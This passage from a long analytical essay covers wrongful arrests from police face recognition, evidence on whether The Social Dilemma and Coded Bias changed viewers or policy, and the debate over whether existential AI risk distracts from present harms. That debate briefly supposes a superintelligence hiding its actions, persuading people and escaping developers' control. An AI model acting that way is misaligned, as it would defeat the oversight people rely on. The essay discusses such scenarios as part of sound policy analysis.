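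That second check doesn't independently confirm the match, because the software has already picked out the faces in a huge collection that most resemble the thief's. If the thief's own picture is missing or hard to match, the best candidate will be an innocent person who looks like the thief, and a witness who compares the two will tend to agree with the software. A larger database makes this worse because it probably contains a closer lookalike.

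The threshold may not help either, because investigators often set it to zero, as Grother and colleagues explain. The software then always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, however poor the resemblance, so a search for someone who isn't in the database returns only the wrong people. The outcome then depends on the person who reads the list, and research has found that people vary widely in how well they compare unfamiliar faces.

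In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams and agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. Other forces have made the same mistake. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he told police he had been more than 300 miles away, and that they relied on the match to reject his alibi. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) likewise faults police in the area for treating lists of candidates as sufficient grounds for arrest.

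A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match. She alleges in a lawsuit that police in North Dakota had no other evidence against her (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). Checking an alibi or phone records would have been a small burden compared with six months in jail.

Written rules alone don't prevent this. Police in Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy of treating matches as no more than leads when a detective had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition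 Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such claims. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the case. But the risk of personal liability gives officers a stronger reason to check a match than a written policy does.

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, put the number of these arrests documented in the United States at nine or more in March 2026, while CBS News reported over a dozen that June. Both figures are minimums, since a suspect may never learn that police got their name from face recognition software. Most of the known victims are not white. That could reflect the software's errors, whose pictures police hold, or whom police choose to search for, and there are too few cases to separate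 these causes.

### How much police use it, and the objection to accuracy

Nobody can calculate the rate of wrongful arrests per face recognition search in the United States, because no federal law requires local police to report their searches and so there is no complete count. A 2016 investigation cited by Buolamwini and Gebru found that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans.

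Britain publishes more about police use of face recognition. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody pictures. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at each possible match, and they must seek other evidence before acting. Those safeguards are sensible, and the Williams case shows why the other evidence must not depend on the suspect's face.

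The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, would want police to stop using face recognition even if it made no false matches and every officer followed the rules. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the group's view that the technology is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not". In the crowd example, a system with no false alerts would still have checked 50,000 people whom nobody suspected of anything. If police kept the results, they could look up who had attended a protest or visited a clinic.

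Supporters answer that London's police delete the data of people who don't match, which removes much of the danger as long as the rule lasts and the police obey it. They also say that officers have always looked for wanted people in crowds, but this comparison is weaker because no officer can remember 18,000 faces or look at three million people in a year. False alerts limit how much police use a system, because each one wastes their time and may bring a complaint. As the software improves, that limit disappears, and only the rules about who goes on a watchlist, where the cameras stand and what police may keep will restrain its use.

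## How many people saw the films and what changed afterwards

The people interviewed in *Coded Bias* wanted laws on who may scan a face and why, and some governments have since passed them. Those in *The Social Dilemma* wanted to change how platforms earn money, but the result so far has mostly been lawsuits and age limits. Supporters of *The Social Dilemma* in particular give it some of the credit for these changes. They can be right only if enough people, or the right few, watched the film and it led somebody to do something they would not otherwise have done.

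### Counting the audience

Netflix (2020) told its shareholders in October that 38 million households had watched *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days. That was about one in five of the company's 195 million memberships. The film was Netflix's second most-watched documentary feature up to then, behind *American Murder*, which the company expected to reach 52 million households.

"Watched" is a generous word here. In a letter that January, Netflix (2020) had announced that it would count a household once somebody chose a title and played at least two minutes of it. Until then a film had counted only if the household got through 70 per cent of it, which for *The Social Dilemma* would have meant about 66 minutes. Netflix said the new method gave figures about 35 per cent higher on average, so a rough conversion is:

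38 million ÷ 1.35 ≈ 28 million households

The true number could be well above or below that, because the 35 per cent is an average across films and series of very different lengths.

Counting households also doesn't show how many people watched the film. A family of four watching together counts once, and so does a student who gives up after the opening titles. *The dilemma*, a page on the film's own website, reported the figure as "38M viewers", which Netflix had not said.

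The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* reports that the film had reached more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries by 2025, but doesn't explain how they were counted. Those are roughly the countries where Netflix operates, so the 190 figure reflects where the film was available more than where people watched it. The 100 million figure is plausible, since two or three viewers in each of the first 38 million households would nearly account for it, and the film stayed on Netflix for years. But nobody outside Netflix can check the figure or find out how many of those viewers finished the film.

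*Coded Bias* has no comparable figure. Sloan Film Summit's *Case Study* (2022) says it was available through more than 80 virtual cinemas, PBS, Netflix, and schools and universities that got it from the distributor Women Make Movies, but gives no audience total for any of them. Netflix announced viewing figures mainly for its hits in those years and none for *Coded Bias*, so the film probably had a much smaller audience than Orlowski's. A class that watches and discusses a film may still get more out of it than a household that has it on in the background.

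Both films won awards. *The Social Dilemma* received seven Primetime Emmy nominations and won two, for writing and editing, which are the two things its critics most often attack. It also won a Webby. Kantayya won best director at the Social Impact Media Awards for *Coded Bias*, as well as a prize at Boston's GlobeDocs festival. The film was also nominated for a News and Documentary Emmy in 2022, according to ITVS, which produces *Independent Lens* for PBS.

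### What the campaigns did

Both directors ran impact campaigns, which are organised efforts to turn viewers into participants. Exposure Labs, Orlowski's production company, supplied discussion guides so that anyone could host a screening. It offered students $500 and a place on a *Newsweek* podcast for the best debates on how to regulate social media, and backed a competition for start-ups with more humane products.

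Kantayya's team worked with students at North Central University in Minnesota on a free curriculum. The team also wrote a Declaration of Data Rights as Human Rights. By 2022, more than a hundred organisers, institutions and prominent thinkers had signed the declaration, and the team was working with Amnesty International on how to publicise it.

Counting these activities only shows how hard the campaigners worked. As evidence that the film changed its viewers, the campaign for *The Social Dilemma* cites two surveys. In the first, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 55 per cent of students said they had discussed the film and 52 per cent said it had changed their perspective.

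That is encouraging for the filmmakers, but it relies on people's own judgment of whether the film changed their perspective. A student may say yes because the film put an existing distrust of Instagram into words, or because yes seems the thoughtful answer. The answers also don't show whether the new perspective lasted or was more accurate than the old one.

UCLA also had ties to the film. In April 2021 the UCLA-based Center for Scholars & Storytellers hosted a conversation about the film and children. Speakers included Caroline Beaton, who oversaw the assessment of Exposure Labs' campaigns. The university then made *The Social Dilemma* the main subject of its campus-wide Common Experience programme for 2021–22 (Busenberg and Beymer, 2022). Their video for the student newspaper, *Demystifying the Dilemma*, includes interviews with Orlowski-Yang and Frances Haugen, either of whom might have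 influenced students who changed their minds that year.

### A ten-point rise in an election year

The second survey result seems stronger. Support for regulating the platforms rose from 53 to 63 per cent during 2020, an election year. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a 10-point difference would rarely occur by chance, so opinion probably did change.

But 2020 gave people many reasons to change their minds about Facebook. Over the summer more than a thousand companies stopped advertising there in protest at hate speech. In October a House subcommittee accused Facebook, Google, Apple and Amazon of abusing their market power. All year the platforms were arguing in public about what to do with false claims about the pandemic and the vote. A comparison of viewers with people who hadn't seen the film would help to separate these causes:

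effect = (change among viewers) − (change among non-viewers)

If support rose by ten points among viewers and by eight among everyone else, the film would account for two points of the rise among viewers. Even that could be too high, since people who choose to watch a documentary about the dangers of social media may already be growing worried faster than other people.

Netflix's own figures put a rough ceiling on what the film could have done directly. About 73 million of its 195 million memberships were in the United States and Canada. If *The Social Dilemma* was equally popular everywhere, some 14 million households in those two countries started it in the first four weeks, or about one household in ten. Just over half of people already supported regulation, so the film could convert at most the remaining 47 per cent of its audience:

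10% × 47% = 4.7 percentage points

So even if the film persuaded every doubter who started it, the first month's viewing would explain less than half of the rise. If the film was twice as popular in those two countries as elsewhere, about 21 million households there started it, and the most that viewing could explain is nearly 7 points, or about two-thirds of the rise. People who watched later or heard about it from friends could add to this, but both estimates already assume that the film persuaded every doubter who started it, which is extremely unlikely.

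Online conversation is also a poor measure. Pulsar's *How Netflix’s The Social Dilemma impacted the Big Tech conversation* (2020), from a company that sells this kind of analysis, found a steep rise in posts linking technology companies to manipulation when the film came out. The discussion was mostly about Facebook and Twitter, with little about Google. Among people who follow technology closely, interest dropped sharply within weeks. Pulsar took this as a sign that the film had made no lasting impression on them, which may be right, although people also stop posting about films they love.

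In *Beyond the Lens* (2025), Naiman, Pessianzadeh and colleagues classified 1,296 sentences from Amazon reviews of six science documentaries. Reviewers most often wrote about the films as films. The researchers say that such comments come from too uncontrolled a setting to support firm conclusions about what viewers learned.

### When people mean to change and don't

A randomised trial solves the problem by letting chance decide who watches. Neither campaign offers one, though it would have been feasible. Yalda Uhls, who founded the UCLA centre, led a partly randomised trial of a Netflix drama about teenage suicide and sexual assault. *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"* (Uhls, Felt and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which involved 157 adolescents. The best evidence on how campaigning documentaries affect viewers comes from films about other subjects.

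The most instructive case is *Good For Us*, a 20-minute film that urges people to eat less meat, dairy and eggs. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues tested it in three experiments (*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, 2021). In the first, they randomly assigned 649 Americans to watch either the documentary or a talk about shame. Twelve days later, they invited the same people to take what looked like an unrelated survey about food. They included questions about sugary drinks and refined grains to keep participants from guessing the purpose and giving the answers the researchers seemed to want.

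The documentary made no detectable difference to what people said they had eaten. The average reduction was under an ounce a week, and the results were compatible with anything from a six-ounce reduction to a five-ounce increase.

In the second experiment the researchers deliberately used a weaker method common in earlier studies, asking people straight after the film what they intended to do. This time the film appeared very effective. Sixty-eight per cent of the documentary's viewers planned to cut down, against 20 per cent of those who had seen the talk.

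In the third experiment, Mathur and colleagues tried to give the film its best chance of working by recruiting people interested in nutrition, asking them to make a pledge and set goals, and emailing them a reminder. Intentions rose again, but eating habits still did not change. One of the researchers worked at the time for the charity that made the film, so the team had no obvious motive to find that it failed.

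The survey of UCLA students resembles the second experiment. Its result would be much more informative if the students had answered questions about their phones two weeks later, in a study that seemed to be about something else.

The University of Oxford's *Evaluating the impact of Blue Planet II on viewers' plastic consumption behaviours* describes a trial that measured what people did rather than what they said they did. Researchers randomly assigned participants to watch either *Blue Planet II*, the BBC series with a well-known episode on ocean plastic, or an older series, *The Blue Planet*, then recorded whether they picked snacks in plastic or in paper. The Independent reported that viewers of *Blue Planet II* became more aware of the problem but didn't choose less plastic. With only 150 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

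Its first author, Matilda Dunn, said in Circular Online's *‘Blue Planet II’ may not have caused a change in plastic consumption* that the series might still have helped by getting people talking and making the topic "more politically palatable". This distinction between changing people's habits and building political support also applies to Orlowski's and Kantayya's films. A person can go on buying plastic bottles and still vote for a tax on them, and someone who can't leave Instagram because all their friends are there might be glad if the law changed it for everybody.

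Follow-up seems to help viewers keep new habits. *Influencing pro-environmental behaviors through visual arts*, a 2025 review, includes a study in which viewers' greener habits faded within six to eight weeks, sometimes to below their starting level. Viewers who got continuing support, some of it through Facebook, kept their habits up. This is a reason to use discussion guides like Orlowski's.

*Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (Barnet and Bossio, 2020) mentions reports that some viewers gave up social media, but there is little sign that many did. American teenagers were leaving Facebook, but they had begun years before the film came out. Fortune (2021) cites a survey in which the share using it at least monthly fell from about 60 per cent in spring 2016 to 27 per cent in autumn 2021. Teenagers in that survey still spent 4.2 hours a day on social media,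 with more of that time on Instagram than on any other platform.

### Which decisions came first

*The Social Dilemma* became widely available on 9 September 2020, and *Coded Bias* on 22 March 2021, when PBS broadcast it. The table compares these dates with those of the main decisions, since a film can't have caused a decision made before people saw it. For each decision, the last column gives an earlier event or document that had a clearer connection to it than either film.

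| Decision | Date | Relevant film widely available? | Closer cause or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco bans face recognition by city agencies | May 2019 | No | Civil liberties campaigns |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restrict sales | June 2020 | No | Killing of George Floyd |
| Boston bans its use by the city | June 2020 | No | Killing of George Floyd |
| Britain's children's design code takes effect | 2 September 2020 | No, by one week | Data protection law of 2018 |
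| European Commission proposes the AI Act | 21 April 2021 | Yes, by a month | Commission white paper of 2020 |
| State attorneys general investigate Instagram | November 2021 | Yes | Haugen's documents |
| States sue Meta | October 2023 | Yes | The investigation |
| Australia sets a minimum age of 16 | November 2024 | Yes | Haidt's book |
| Two juries find against Meta | March 2026 | Yes | Internal documents and testimony |

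### Face recognition

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Two days later, Amazon announced that police could not use its face recognition product for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. *Coded Bias* had played at Sundance by then, but its release in virtual cinemas was still five months away.

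None of the three companies mentioned the film. Protests over police racism had made selling facial recognition to police embarrassing, and Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji had spent two years publishing evidence that made the sales hard to defend. Their research therefore helped produce both the film and the conditions for the moratoria. A viewer who learned about both in 2021 could easily suppose that the film had led to the moratoria.

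The moratoria also had limited effect. IBM had only a small share of the market for police facial recognition, and many police forces bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which made no such promise. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021, a few weeks after *Coded Bias* reached Netflix. This is the only corporate decision whose timing suggests the film might have influenced it, but Amazon did not credit the film.

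Several cities also restricted facial recognition before Coded Bias was broadcast on PBS. San Francisco did so eight months before the film's Sundance premiere, and Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed in 2019. Boston's council voted for a ban in June 2020, and Minneapolis's did in February 2021, a month before the broadcast. New Orleans restricted police use in December 2020 but loosened its rules in 2022, after the film had reached Netflix, amid concern about violent crime.

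The campaign was already winning when Kantayya filmed it, but *Coded Bias* could still have helped. A tenants' group or a council member could show the film to people who would never read an audit, and these local uses would leave few traces. Helping the campaign in this way is different from setting off the bans.

The timing leaves slightly more room for influence in Europe. Netflix added *Coded Bias* only 16 days before the Commission proposed its AI Act, far too late for the film to have shaped the draft, and the Commission had been consulting on remote face recognition since February 2020. But the European Parliament and national governments argued over the text until December 2023, and anyone involved could have watched the film by then.

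The finished law's prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Police may not identify people in public places in real time by face or other biometric features, except to find missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, they normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

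The preamble to the EU's AI Act makes two arguments that also appear in *Coded Bias*: inaccurate systems can produce discriminatory results, and constant surveillance can discourage people from assembling freely. European civil liberties groups were making both arguments before Kantayya finished her film, and the Act mentions neither her nor the film.

### The lawsuits against Meta

The Center for Humane Technology says that the attorneys general of 42 states sued Meta in 2023 for designing addictive features that harm children, and that they "directly cited" *The Social Dilemma* as a catalyst.

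The first half of CHT's claim needs a small correction. In October 2023, 33 states filed one joint suit in federal court, while eight other states and the District of Columbia sued separately. CHT offers no quotation, court filing or name to support the second half. On the same page, CHT credits the film with energising parents' groups and gives as examples one organisation "and TK", an editor's placeholder for a missing fact.

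The attorneys general announced their investigation of Instagram in November 2021, 14 months after Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* and two months after the first stories based on Haugen's documents. Their announcement referred to reports about Meta's own research on young users, which suggests that those reports, rather than the film, prompted the investigation. The research also gave the states evidence of what Meta knew, which a prosecutor needs to accuse a company of misleading the public. The film couldn't provide that evidence because most of Orlowski's interviewees had left the platforms years earlier.

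Some of the 42 officials may well have seen *The Social Dilemma* and told Harris that it moved them. That would be decent evidence of its effect on those officials, but it wouldn't show that the states would have stayed out of court without it. CHT's other claim, that the film "laid the cultural groundwork", is easier to believe, though also nearly impossible to test.

CHT also says the film "helped spur" the lawsuits by families and school districts against Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap. These suits began to arrive in large numbers in 2022, again after Haugen's disclosures. They do share the film's focus on design. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs target features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and notifications timed to bring a child back. Raskin and Kendall had described such features in much the same way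 on camera.

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles accepted a version of this argument. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked as a child. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. Jurors heard Zuckerberg testify and saw internal documents, whereas Orlowski's film had illustrated the argument with three men in a control room. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking a consumer protection law. That case was mostly about whether Meta had misled people about the danger of sexual exploitation, which is not the film's main subject.

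Lindsey Graham, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, recommended *The Social Dilemma* at a November 2020 hearing with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Twitter's Jack Dorsey, but no law came out of that hearing.

### Age limits and feed rules

CHT also links *The Social Dilemma* to age-appropriate design codes, which require online services to consider children's interests when they design a product. The British code that served as the model took effect a week before Netflix released the film. The film could have helped to win votes for California's 2022 law, which copied much of the British code, but a federal judge blocked that law the following year.

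Australia went further in November 2024, when its parliament required the main platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. The rule took effect in December 2025. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, had made a state proposal that helped start the national push. He said he acted because his wife had read Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it.

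Haidt appears in *The Social Dilemma* and says in its closing credits that he would prefer children to stay off social media until 16. The film may have contributed to the Australian law by bringing a larger audience to Haidt and then to his book. But he was already writing about teenagers and social media before Orlowski interviewed him, and he probably would have written the book anyway.

An age limit also keeps some users off the feed without changing the feed or the business model that the film criticises. Ben's mother might welcome it, but a platform can still award 15 points for a comment and sell the attention of everyone over 16. Governments have not taken up Zuboff's proposal to ban trading in predictions or Toscano's proposal to tax data.

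The European Union's Digital Services Act is the law that comes closest to the film's diagnosis. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user, and to assess the risks that their recommender systems create. The Commission was already preparing the law when Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* on 9 September 2020. Its public consultation had closed the day before, and it proposed the law that December.

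## Whether concern about future catastrophe draws attention from present harm

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. People who had spent years campaigning for limits on face recognition or addictive feeds now had to compete for attention with a more dramatic subject. Buolamwini complained that concern about extinction was diverting money and legislators' attention from existing harm, and many others said the same that year.

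The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harm. This is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it, but evidence about one of the three doesn't settle the others. For example, voters might care as much as ever about biased software even if foundations stopped funding research on it.

### The argument, premise by premise

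Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay, gave the fullest early version. In outline, they reason like this:

1. People, governments and funders have limited attention, time and money.
2. Making extinction from AI a global priority would use some of it.
3. Some of what it used would otherwise have gone to present harm.
4. Present harm is well documented and extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, so this would be a bad exchange.
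5. Therefore extinction from AI should not be a global priority, though some people should go on studying it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third may be false even if they are true. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may make room by dropping one about a chip maker's profits rather than one about a wrongful arrest. Readers alarmed by the extinction story may also take more interest in the next story about AI, whatever its subject.

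The fourth premise depends on a probability. Richards and colleagues compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. But nobody needs infinity to make the case for worrying. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, the expected number of deaths at two different probabilities is:

8 billion × 1/100 = 80 million

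8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

Someone who believes the second probability might reasonably see extinction as a distraction, but someone who believes the first won't. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from a European campaign group, objects that such probabilities are only expert opinions about something that has never happened. It also objects to multiplying them by countless future generations, because then no present injustice could matter by comparison. The sum above leaves out future generations, so it avoids only the second objection.

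Other critics make a more political case: that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, puts technology executives in charge of the policy debate, lets companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) asked whether each supposed effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harm. Investment in generative AI, for example, had grown nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the concern about existential risk. They found the argument as a whole "largely unsupported", but accepted that there could be some trade-offs.

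The distraction argument can still be true even if it is unsupported, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But people on the other side may have interests too. Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted the debate to focus on current problems. The distraction argument may suit companies that want fewer rules on their next models.

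### The case for working on both

Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present and future harms often have the same causes. One cause is that developers don't know how to make a system do exactly what they intend. For example, an American health system used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the software measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. Facebook made the same kind of mistake when it counted comments to measure meaningful conversation, and safety researchers fear the same kind of mistake in a far more capable system.

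The other shared cause is pressure to move fast with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority, trying to be more efficient, used risk profiles to accuse families of fraud and wrongly drove tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power, and more money for research outside industry. Audits already find bias in face recognition, and they might also find that a model can escape its developers' control.

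They also argue that waiting is dangerous because, even if machines that outthink people are 20 years away, that is little time to build institutions to govern them. The European Union took from April 2021 to December 2023 to agree on its AI Act.

Richards and colleagues think there will be time to act, because an AI that wanted to get rid of people would first have to replace the humans who build its power stations, chips and data centres. Automating all of that work would take many steps, and people could stop at any of them.

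Swoboda and colleagues accept that such checkpoints exist but trust only those that come before anyone builds a superintelligence, because it could then earn money, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. Even the early checkpoints work only if somebody recognises the warning and is willing to act on it, and a company that expects its rival to carry on has a strong reason not to act. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, refers to the general point that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

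### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about harms such as bias and misinformation, five about its benefits, or none. Each headline came with a few lines of text. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in subject more than in tone.

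Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The first two "earlier" figures come from the February experiment and the other two from May.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
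| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Of these figures, only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction without reliably making them less worried about anything else. Participants also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. These results are somewhat reassuring about *The AI Doc*, which covers extinction before present harm.

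Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, though, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. Reading five headlines in a single sitting is also a poor substitute for months of news coverage. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and agenda-setting. Institutions could shift their priorities even if public opinion did not change.

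### Where the money goes

In 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs that concern about future catastrophe was drawing attention from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his indicators, which include Google searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates and grants to organisations that work on present harm.

The grants are the most informative evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the spring's headlines about extinction, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harm.

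The search data were more mixed. When people searched more for existential risk, they also tended to search more for the Algorithmic Justice League, but less for copyright. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI in general, so these correlations can't establish whether interest in one topic affected interest in another.

This doesn't look like a collapse in funding, but the evidence covers only a few months and a handful of grants. The rise also doesn't show how much more the foundations might have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. AlgorithmWatch points to the much larger sums given to work on future risks, including $336 million for AI safety from Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of effective altruism.

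That comparison shows which cause has richer donors, but not that one took money from the other. Without AI safety, Open Philanthropy would more likely have spent the money on malaria, pandemics or farm animals than on Gebru's institute. The distraction argument is stronger within a single budget, because an AI company with 50 safety researchers has to choose what they work on. AlgorithmWatch complains that work on long-term risk takes up much of the money for alignment research, which can lead researchers to neglect nearer problems such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

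### Two fields that mostly ignore each other

If researchers in AI ethics and AI safety were competing for the same resources, their papers might show it. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keyword counts, they classed 2,959 as purely about ethics, 2,874 as purely about safety, and 609 as about both. They then linked authors who had written papers together and put collaboration within one field at 83.1 per cent.

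They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields and found that 88.1 per cent ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and could easily break down. But when they randomly shuffled the ethics and safety labels among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people hold this network together however the labels are assigned, so the 88.1 per cent is very weak evidence about ethics and safety in particular.

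A better measure is the share of pairs of researchers, one from each field, who are connected by five links or fewer. That share was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random, so the separation is real but moderate. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score each paper on how far it dealt with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields. These scores placed a very large share of the papers in a disengaged group. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned safety research, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned ethics research. Outside the disengaged group, 72 papers set the two agendas side by side and 59 tried to connect them. Of the 32 hostile papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety. The small counts are approximate,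 because the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model.

Even the papers that engaged with the other field rarely rejected anything outright. Of the 1,254 positions the model recorded on particular risks and remedies, under 2 per cent disputed the risk or remedy. Papers engaged with the other field most often on the question of which values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 connecting papers worked on making models robust against attack, which is a large part of safety research.

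The public quarrel therefore involves few people, and they conduct most of it in interviews, newspaper articles and social media posts, which neither study covered. Most researchers take no part in it, but that doesn't refute the distraction argument, since two fields can compete for the same students and grants without citing each other.

### What governments do

A trade-off seems most likely in regulation. A legislature can pass only a limited number of laws each year, and a law written for one danger can miss another. A law that covered only models trained with enormous computing power would leave out the formula that scored Daniel Santos and the software that led police to Robert Williams.

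California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason in 2024 when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He said the bill overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could be just as disruptive. He also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content that year. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions as evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harm. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

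Some of that evidence is now out of date. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month their analysis appeared. The order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, so revoking it was a setback for people worried about catastrophe as well. Trump objected to regulation that might slow American companies, and that objection threatens efforts to address both present harm and future catastrophe.

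The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers connected with catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That is a fair defence of one summit, provided those bodies were doing the work. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports the House of Lords' view that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although nobody could rule catastrophe out.

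AlgorithmWatch offers evidence of influence in Washington. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people concerned about future catastrophe had good access to him. To show that they drew attention from present harm, AlgorithmWatch would also need to find work on present harm that Heinrich dropped or neglected as a result.

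People concerned about future catastrophe and people concerned about present harm sometimes want opposite rules. Richards and colleagues give the example of companies that publish their models for anyone to download. Restricting this could keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and help the largest companies keep their lead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a similar finding that some methods of making language models less abusive had biased them against marginalised groups. In such cases, a legislator who paid full attention to both concerns would still have to choose between them.

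### How present systems could raise existential risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, try to connect the two concerns. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that isn't itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to cope with one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead a country to build or use worse weapons. They argue that ordinary AI systems can also be risk factors, even without superintelligence.

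Part of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument closely matches *The Social Dilemma* and cites a list of harms kept by the Center for Humane Technology. Like Harris, they think social media feeds make other dangers harder to deal with. They argue that feeds divide the public, a divided public elects politicians who won't compromise, and the country then handles a pandemic, climate change or a nuclear crisis badly. They point to the conspiracy theories about vaccines that spread on social media during the Covid pandemic.

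A chain like this is only as strong as its links. Suppose, purely for illustration, that feeds have a 30 per cent chance of seriously dividing a country, that such a division has a 30 per cent chance of paralysing its government in a crisis, and that paralysis has a 30 per cent chance of turning the crisis into a catastrophe:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent

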